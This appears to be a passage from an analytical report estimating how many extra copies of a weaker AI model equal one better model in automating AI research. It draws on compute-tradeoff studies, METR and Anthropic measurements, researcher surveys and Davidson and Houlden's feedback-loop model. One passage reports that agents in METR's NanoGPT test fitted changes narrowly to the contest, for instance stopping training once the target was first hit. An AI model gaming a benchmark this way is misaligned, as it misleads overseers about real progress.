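Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made similar estimates for a wider range of AI systems in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023). For each of several techniques, they estimated how much inference compute (the computation used to run a finished model) a developer could save by training more, or how much training compute by using more inference compute, with performance unchanged. They counted only the range in which the trade was better than six to one. The last column of this table follows from their ranges, as reproduced in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

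| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Doublings of inference worth one doubling of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 |
| Tree search, as in Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1 |
| Pruning, which removes parts of a trained network | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | about 1 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 1.45 |
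| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2 |

They also looked at chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but couldn't put numbers on it.

Only the two rows on repeated attempts compare a better model with more copies of a worse one. In these rows, a better model is worth fewer attempts when answers are hard to check, probably because of the six-to-one limit. When checking is hard, extra attempts soon become almost useless, and the estimate leaves out everything beyond that point. The averages therefore exclude the cases in which quality is worth most.

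The best way to divide a fixed amount of computation also depends on how much a developer will use the model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, usually known by the first half of its title, compares a small model that thinks for longer with one about 14 times its size. The larger model costs more to train, so for the same total budget the small model can spend more on each question. According to *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), if the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small model's inference compute can rise by a factor of:

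M + 3(M − 1) × (training tokens / inference tokens)

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes. With M at 14, a developer that expects to process a tenth as many tokens in use as in training can give the small model about 400 times as much computation per question. If it expects to process ten times as many tokens in use as in training, the factor is only 18. Extra thinking generally worked better than a larger model when use was light. A laboratory that runs millions of AI researchers uses its model heavily, so the one-off cost of training a better model is small compared with the cost of running it.

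Such a laboratory may also prefer a model smaller than the largest it can train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) jointly optimizes model size, the amount of training data and the number of attempts. On eight tasks, the best choice was a smaller model trained on far more data than the usual scaling rules recommend. A laboratory can therefore use some of its extra training to improve the model's quality and some to make each copy take less compute to run.

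### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. At 0.01%, it takes about 6,930 attempts, and at zero, no number of attempts is enough.

When success is rare, the number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to the success rate p. The exchange rate between training compute and attempts then depends on how fast training raises p. Doubling the training compute is equivalent to one doubling of attempts if it doubles p, and to two doublings if it quadruples p.

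In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If it had had the same 0.02% chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them, so most of the problems must have been far harder for the model than its average suggests. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included less code.

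This variation between problems slows the returns to extra attempts. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a slower pattern across sets of mathematics problems, where the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls only as a power of the number of attempts. The first attempts solve the easier problems, and the remaining problems need many more attempts.

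Several attempts with a weaker model can still be cheaper and more successful than one attempt with a better model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system fixed 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

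Brown and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the same total inference compute, and which one did better depended on the task. The smaller model solved more problems on all three mathematics tests, while the larger one did better on competitive programming at almost every level of compute.

Within a family of models, the curves relating attempts to problems solved had similar shapes, with better models' curves shifted towards fewer attempts. A constant γ would produce this pattern, because a given gain in quality would always be worth the same multiple of attempts. The pattern does not extend to the Pythia result.

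### Finding the successful attempt

All these figures are based on the assumption that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Software tests can do this for code and proof checkers for formal mathematics, but most word problems have no such tool. Brown and colleagues therefore tried choosing the most common answer, or the one a second model rated highest. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of a set of mathematics problems for which a Llama model produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the best selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

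Even a fairly good checker can accept more wrong answers than correct ones when success is rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are correct, 1,000 attempts yield 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones that pass, so only one accepted answer in six is correct. Making more attempts leaves that proportion unchanged. A better model that succeeds 10% of the time raises it to more than two thirds. Checking the accepted answers again would also help, but only if the checker doesn't repeat its mistakes.

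Real tests have such flaws. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. In the programming contest data, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

In AI research, checking an idea is often the most expensive part. Suppose a laboratory can judge a new training method only with a run that costs $1 million. If a model's proposals succeed 1% of the time, an even chance of finding one good method takes $69 million in runs, however little the copies of the model cost. A better model with a 10% success rate needs only seven runs, which saves $62 million. If each check cost a dollar, it would save only $62. Evidence from coding and mathematics tests, where checks are cheap, therefore probably understates the value of a better model in research with expensive experiments.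 That evidence should be a better guide to work such as making a model cheaper to run, where a laboratory can measure the result quickly.

### What newer models add

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what newer models gain from extra attempts and thinking time. Their main experiment gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, between 5 and 30 million tokens for each attempt at a task. They also used results from earlier cybersecurity tests. They then divided the improvement between generations into three parts:

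- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its runs.
- Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

Newer models had greater reach on all six sets of tasks in this analysis and greater reliability on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving.

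If a newer model were only more efficient, an older one could match it by using a fixed multiple of the newer model's tokens. An older model that has stopped improving with more tokens can't do this. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) likewise suggests that new models reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost. So a constant exchange rate between the two models' tokens may hold for tasks that both can do but be far too low at the limit of the older model's ability.

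Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July 2026, shows both kinds of gain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26% fewer steps. A laboratory could match that gain by running the older model for about a third more steps. But Opus 5 also solved five tasks that every previous model had failed in ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar game-like environments. Nobody knows how many attempts the earlier models would have needed to solve them.

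McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter parallel runs that used the same total number of tokens. Parallel runs helped most on medical and general-knowledge questions, which a model can answer without tools, and least on tasks such as software engineering, where a model works in an environment that changes as it acts. AI research is much more like the latter, so a laboratory may get less from extra copies of a model than tests of separate questions suggest.

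Feedback made a large difference on some tasks. Letting models try again raised their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by 25 percentage points when McFadyen and colleagues told them whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without that feedback. A checker therefore also helps a model decide whether to keep searching.

### Spending more on a research task

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) applies this kind of test to AI research. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a human researcher and an AI agent would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to spend over five days on speeding up the training of NanoGPT.

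GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, made no real progress at any level of spending. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so doubling the budget from $5,000 to $10,000 added about as much as doubling it from $500 to $1,000.

We can't calculate a finite exchange rate between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 from these runs, because GPT-5 never reached a gain to compare. This is consistent with some improvements being out of its reach, but METR reports only one run for each model, and another run might have found something. Experiments also accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so the extra money mostly paid for tests rather than more thinking.

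The two older models had appeared to make progress until METR repeated the measurements. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many versions will find some that look faster. If it times 650 equally good versions once each, the one with the best time will still appear about three standard deviations better than average. METR re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, which was practical because a training run took less than two minutes. A laboratory can't repeat a run that takes months that many times.

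Reliable timing still wasn't a sufficient check. Some of the changes worked only because the agents had fitted them closely to this one contest, for example by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", although one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, was the kind that human experts often contribute.

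The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it takes $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The estimate affects the comparison between models much less. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have similar horizons under each assumption, and GPT-5 has none. METR's test predates Opus 5 and other models released that summer.

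### From the 2023 estimates to an exchange rate

Cunningham and colleagues base their γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 on Villalobos and Atkinson. They don't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Most of the 2023 techniques imply that doubling training compute is equivalent to doubling inference compute once or twice. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the same range in reverse, where a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of between about 3 and 10.

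On their capability scale, the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, one doubling of effective compute is worth about 6.5 doublings of capability. For those 6.5 doublings of capability to be worth between one and two doublings of copies, γ has to lie between:

1/6.5 ≈ 0.15 and 2/6.5 ≈ 0.31

One extra point on the index is then worth roughly 16 to 35% more copies. Multiplying γ by 6.5 turns it back into an exchange rate of between about 1 and 2. The index cancels out, so although it covers recent models, all the evidence about the exchange rate still comes from the 2023 study.

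If AI did all the research and experiments were no constraint, an exchange rate between 1 and 2 would exceed the threshold of 0.5 to 0.8 implied by Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r. With Cunningham and colleagues' own return to research of about 1, the threshold would be about 1, which is the bottom of the exchange rate's range.

A later comparison gives a similar figure. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* looks at how many tokens models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, so one doubling of training was worth nearly 1.2 doublings of tokens. (MIRI describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but its token counts give 1.16.)

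However, a larger model uses more compute per token. Under DeepMind's scaling rule, ten times the training compute produces a model about 3.2 times as large, which uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The better model then reduces computation by a factor of only 4.5, and the exchange rate falls to about 0.7.

The higher figure is still more relevant for a software feedback loop. Better algorithms on the same chips give a better model of the original size, so each token takes as much computation as before. The 2023 estimates count computation, including the extra computation needed to run larger models. If those models followed DeepMind's rule, the estimates understate the value of better algorithms by about half a doubling, and a range of 1 to 2 becomes 1.5 to 2.5.

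This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their γ is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and model generations. Tree search in a board game and network pruning may have little to do with how a research agent improves. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that the trade also holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. A forecast that applies the same exchange rate through many doublings of software soon leaves that range.

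The tasks were also short. A programming contest problem has a known answer, and an AI model can attempt it thousands of times in a day, whereas a research project may take months. The O-ring model implies that quality is worth more in long projects where mistakes are found late, so a better AI model may be worth more extra attempts in research than in programming contests.

The attempts in Brown and colleagues' experiments were independent, which probably biases the estimate in the other direction. No attempt could use anything learned from another, so later attempts might repeat earlier mistakes. Researchers read one another's results, and copies of an AI model could do the same. Sharing results would make extra copies more useful, which would lower the exchange rate unless better models also learn more from other copies' results.

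## Surveys and measurements inside AI companies

Programming contests and speed records only approximate the work of an AI laboratory. Laboratory staff can compare their colleagues on real projects, and AI companies can now compare successive models on them too. Most of this evidence shows how able researchers and models are, but little of it shows how many extra researchers would contribute as much as a given gain in ability.

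### What researchers think better colleagues are worth

For *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) surveyed friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the respondent's company were as good as its best person, compared with everyone being as good as its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times.

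The same forecast also contains a figure of 2.5, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated themselves rather than taking it from a survey. A real company already employs some excellent people, so they estimated that raising its staff to the level of the best would capture half of the gain. On a multiplicative scale, half of 6.25 is its square root, 2.5. Their 90% interval was 1.25 to 5.

The figure that applies to AI depends on the workforce being replaced. If a laboratory replaces its human staff with AI systems as good as its best researcher, the figure is 2.5, though the systems' shared blind spots would reduce it. If the laboratory already runs a million copies of a model that works like its median researcher, and replaces them with a million copies of one that works like its best, the figure is 6.25, because the old workforce had no exceptional researchers.

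The respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments, which leaves about 1.9 for everything else. If they are right, ability matters mainly because it saves experiments, and extra copies are a poor substitute for that. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that having 30 times as many researchers, when all already work 30 times faster than people, would only triple the pace of progress. On their figures, raising everyone to the level of the best would help almost as much as a thirtyfold increase in numbers.

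All of this rests on guesses by eight acquaintances about a hypothetical company where everyone is as good as the best researcher. A laboratory's best researcher may also get the most computation and the strongest collaborators, and everyone at the company couldn't have a larger share of the chips. A respondent who simply multiplied the best researcher's current output by the number of researchers would therefore give too high an answer.

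The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague working at 30 times human speed. Their direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5, but their estimates of the separate benefits, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts, multiplied to about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimates had the same problem. The separate benefits they listed for superhuman AI researchers multiplied to 417, which they thought too high, while two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24. They found that agreement surprising and relied on it, but both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for quality, so the agreement can't confirm that factor.

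The AI Futures model, which succeeded this forecast in December 2025, draws on a later survey with 12 respondents. Their answers imply that each standard deviation of research taste is worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as it is on average between the median and the top. This is slight evidence that returns to ability don't flatten among the best people, though the answers are still only opinions.

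Professional forecasters have been more cautious about acceleration in general. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters". According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. These answers are compatible with the figure of 6.25, because they also reflect doubts about whether AI will match top researchers by then.

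### Tests of research judgement

If choosing experiments accounts for most of the difference between good and average researchers, it matters how well AI models do it. The published tests of this seem to give conflicting results.

The most favourable result comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). Anthropic looked at sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude models on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time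 for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

This doesn't mean that Claude makes better research decisions than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also won 20% of those, it would do better than the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were of the weaker kind. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all faced the same 129 moments. But the 13-point improvement is only about twice its standard error, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

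*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the bigger decision of whether one research project is more promising than another. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with those choices 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

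The margin of error for each model is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests. Extra thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. Baig and colleagues also tried it on four other models, but none improved in both versions of the test, so more computation did not reliably improve their judgement.

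Part of the gap may come from the models misreading the task. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the pairs where the two proposals addressed different questions. Its overall score implies that it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals addressed the same question. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although their instructions included a rubric advising against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on those pairs rose by 17 points. A laboratory could make that improvement without training a better model.

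The answers counted as correct in this test are also opinions, since nobody carried out the projects. If two researchers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement implies that each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. But if both are influenced by the same trends in their field, they could agree just as often and be wrong more often. A model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

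Epoch AI applied a tougher standard, grading models as it would grade an employee. Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. An earlier round in October had 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models earned 65% of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

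METR's results show the same split between tasks that a program can score and tasks that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

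Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Anthropic compared its models with a human decision known to be poor, Baig and colleagues compared theirs with a second expert's opinion, and Hong compared models' finished work with what a professional would deliver. The same model could easily win the first comparison and lose the last. The size of the decision also matters. The next step in a debugging session depends on facts already in the logs, and its result often arrives within minutes, so developers can train models on many such decisions. It may take months to learn whether a research proposal was right. Models may therefore become excellent at choosing the next step in an experiment long before they become good at choosing a research programme.

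### What one more index point is worth

A test of taste can't show how much better taste would speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues approach that question through general capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the return to research is 1, their three-factor condition requires one more point on the index to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

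Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on the effect of a single point, so they estimated an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all, so the calculation starts from no gain. For the end of the period, it uses Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is, per point:

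ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09

This is about 9%, below the threshold. At 15% a point, the staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

The result is an average, but whether progress accelerates now depends on the value of the latest point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each of those would have been worth 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising, because GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 did.

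The fourfold gain is probably too high. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make a point worth only 2 to 4%. The poll also covers only employees' output, which is just part of the research effort. If labour has a weight of one half, as in Davidson and Houlden's equation, staff who produce four times as much only double the research effort, and a point is worth about 4% instead of 9%.

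The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. The comparison between 9% and 15% is therefore weak evidence that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in early 2026, and it provides little evidence about the end of the year.

The index is a rough measure of research ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so which is the better researcher depends on how much of the research is programming. Hong found a larger discrepancy between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which score about the same on the index, but Fable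 5.2 did 17 percentage points better on Epoch's own work.

### Why uplift isn't a measure of quality

Uplift is the gain in output that people get from using AI. It rises when models do better work, but also when people hand over more of their tasks.

Suppose a researcher divides the week equally among four kinds of work, and an AI model takes over two of them, so that they no longer take any time. The researcher can now finish twice as many projects. If the next model also takes over a third kind, the researcher can finish four times the original number, even if that model is no better than the old one at the first two kinds. If the next model instead took over nothing new but designed experiments that were twice as informative, the number of projects would stay at twice the original, and a measure of uplift based on that number would not show the improvement.

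Uplift from automation also doesn't grow at a steady rate. By Amdahl's law, automating the first 5% of the work raises output by about 5%, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it. Once AI does all the work, further gains have to come from more, faster or better copies. The 9% from Anthropic's poll comes from a period of rapid automation, so it is a poor guide to what a point will be worth when people no longer do any of the work.

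Companies have also been running their models much more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long they would take a person) that its agents completed rose from 23% in March to an estimated 46%. By then, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Some of the benefit to researchers must come from using more AI, as well as from using better AI.

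An experiment at Anthropic in April 2026 can't separate the effect of better researchers from the effect of more researchers. Two human researchers spent about a week on a question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If the human researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

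People also change what they work on. In the same month, Claude made more than 800 software fixes that, according to the engineer in charge, would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on them, so the work was worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking only about projects that staff would have pursued anyway.

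The gain looks smaller in measures that are closer to research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Research staff estimated that their own output had risen about fourfold. METR assessed the company's overall pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

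Outsiders can't check much of that assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even with all the evidence, they couldn't infer the return to smarter AI researchers from the overall pace of progress, because over the same period companies improved their models, ran more copies of them and gave them more of the work.

### Comparing better and worse models directly

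To measure quality alone, a lab has to vary the model and hold everything else fixed. The closest attempt so far is a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

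Without random assignment, keen users of AI might choose the newer model, and without a fixed task, participants could switch to work that suits that model. If Fable 5 scored four points more than Opus 4.6 on the Epoch index, a speedup of 1.8 would mean about 15% per point, and if it scored eight points more, about 7%. But a program can time a script within minutes, so the result may not apply to research that needs more judgement. METR also measured the speedup in hours of human work, which doesn't show how many extra copies of Opus 4.6 would have produced the same speedup.

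A laboratory could find out with a larger experiment that gives some teams the new model, some the old one, and others the old one with two, four or eight times as many copies. All the teams would need similar people, the same software tools and equal computation for experiments. The two models should ideally be the same size, so that each copy takes the same computation to run. Suppose the new model has four times the effective compute of the old one, and teams with the old model need eight times as many copies to do equally well. Two doublings of effective compute are then worth three doublings of copies, which is an exchange rate of 1.5. If teams with the old model can't catch up with any number of copies, extra quantity can't replace quality on that task.

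Measuring small differences between models would require many teams. Suppose that, among teams with the same resources, one that is a standard deviation above average achieves about 65% more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 15%, the laboratory would need about 200 teams with each model. It would need only about a dozen with each to detect a gain as large as the one in METR's pilot. To reduce the number of teams needed, the laboratory could compare models several points apart, or have every team use both models on different projects so that differences between teams matter less.

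Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and of computation for experiments, to see how well one can replace the other. They acknowledge that this would be expensive with human researchers and propose using AI researchers instead. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computation, or with both. Their answers would be guesses, like those in the AI 2027 survey, but managers already choose between staff and computation when they set budgets. A laboratory could also ask how much more progress they would make if the same number of AI researchers were replaced with the next model.

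## Models that convert quality into an equivalent number of researchers

Nobody has measured the exchange rate on real AI research, so anyone who wants a single value of r for AI researchers has to choose an exchange rate. Davidson and Houlden do this openly. They start from the computer vision estimate of about 1.4 and double it, because better algorithms also make each copy more capable. This doubling amounts to an exchange rate of 2. Four further adjustments bring r down to 1.2. With an exchange rate of 1, the same calculation would give an r well below 1.

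### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden chose the exchange rate of 2 as a compromise between about 1.7, which toy machine-learning experiments suggested, and about 2.5, which studies of human productivity suggested. They gave more weight to the experiments. This table shows their calculation repeated with each of those values and with an exchange rate of 1.

| Adjustment | Factor | Rate of 1 | Rate of 1.7 | Rate of 2 (theirs) | Rate of 2.5 |
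|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More able models | the exchange rate | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 1.45 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| No growth in computation for experiments | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 9/16 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns worsening by 2030 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

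Every step is a multiplication, so the final r is about 0.6 times the exchange rate. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, which requires an exchange rate above about 1.7. The toy experiments gave a rate of about 1.7, so if Davidson and Houlden had used those experiments alone, r would have been almost exactly 1.

The paper's text doesn't show how the 1.7 was calculated. Elsewhere, Davidson has summarised the machine-learning evidence as showing that each doubling of training computation doubles output per unit of computation one to two times. The 2023 estimates of trade-offs between training and inference give the same range, so the 1.7 probably comes from the same kind of evidence, which relies on board games and short tasks.

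The other factors are also partly guesses. The factor of 1.45 covers fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model. Davidson thought these might raise r by up to a factor of two and chose a value near the middle of that range.

The factor of 0.75 reduces r for a laboratory that stops adding chips. Davidson and Houlden keep this reduction small because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and companies can't run more of those than they used to. The right reduction depends on how fast the number of useful experiments grew in the past. If it didn't grow, the historical r already describes a laboratory with a fixed supply of experiments and needs no reduction. If it grew as fast as the number of researchers, r should fall by half, because their equation gives labour and experiments equal weight, and their final estimate would be 0.8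 instead of 1.2.

The 9/16 is the ratio of two doubling times for training efficiency in computer vision. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 9 months, while OpenAI's measurements, which tracked one fixed level of performance, give 16 months. They attribute the difference to growing hardware, since each increase in scale let researchers look for algorithms that nobody could try before. A laboratory with fixed hardware would no longer get these easy discoveries.

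For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that any algorithm could achieve. They put that limit about ten orders of magnitude away and expect software to cover three of them by 2030, so r falls by 30%. They estimated the limit by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of human learning, and they call the estimate "especially speculative". Without this step, r would be 1.7, and an exchange rate of 1.2 would be enough for acceleration.

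Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. If the range shifts with the exchange rate but keeps its width on that scale, the chance is 27% at an exchange rate of 1, about 50% at 1.7 and 68% at 2.5.

The exchange rate also affects how much progress follows. When AI takes over the research in the model, software progress speeds up by a median factor of eight, and the feedback loop then raises or lowers that pace. With median values for everything else, the first year brings about three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates. An exchange rate of 2.5 raises this to about 3.7 years' worth. An exchange rate of 1 lowers it to 1.4, and progress would already be slowing down, though it would still be faster than it is now.

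### Counting only cheaper copies

Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from efficiency alone, which avoids having to convert quality into a number of researchers. They again start with 1.4, then reduce it to about 1 because, under DeepMind's scaling rule, a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of two to four. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that reduce the compute finished models need, such as lower numerical precision and passing easy tasks to smaller models. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even if models never become more capable.

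However, this variant omits the last three reductions in the table. They would seem to apply here too, because a laboratory that uses its discoveries to run more copies has the same fixed supply of chips as one that builds better models, and is just as close to the limits of software. Multiplying the three factors gives about 0.3, which lowers the range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. If the reductions are right, extra copies alone can't sustain acceleration, and the main estimate of 1.2 is above 1 only because of the conversion for quality. Both versions probably exceed 1 if the reductions are wrong. The variant therefore doesn't show that the main result is robust to the choice of exchange rate.

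### One standard deviation at a time

Davidson accepts the objection that no number of average researchers can replace a genius, but he thinks quality can still be converted into headcount. He asks how many average researchers would match one who is slightly better than average, and that number is finite.

Suppose that raising everyone's ability by one standard deviation helps as much as tripling the number of researchers, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Davidson then assumes that every further standard deviation also makes progress 1.5 times as fast. After an increase of nearly six standard deviations, research goes ten times as fast, and the model treats this as equivalent to a 500-fold increase in headcount. But 500 times as many average researchers might not make research ten times as fast.

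Davidson counts gains in quality as extra copies, and he assumes that extra copies keep helping at the same rate however many there already are. He considers both assumptions unrealistic but hopes that the errors roughly cancel. Most of the model's enormous headcount represents gains in quality, so the model predicts the right pace of progress if quality keeps helping at a constant rate, even though its number of copies is fictional.

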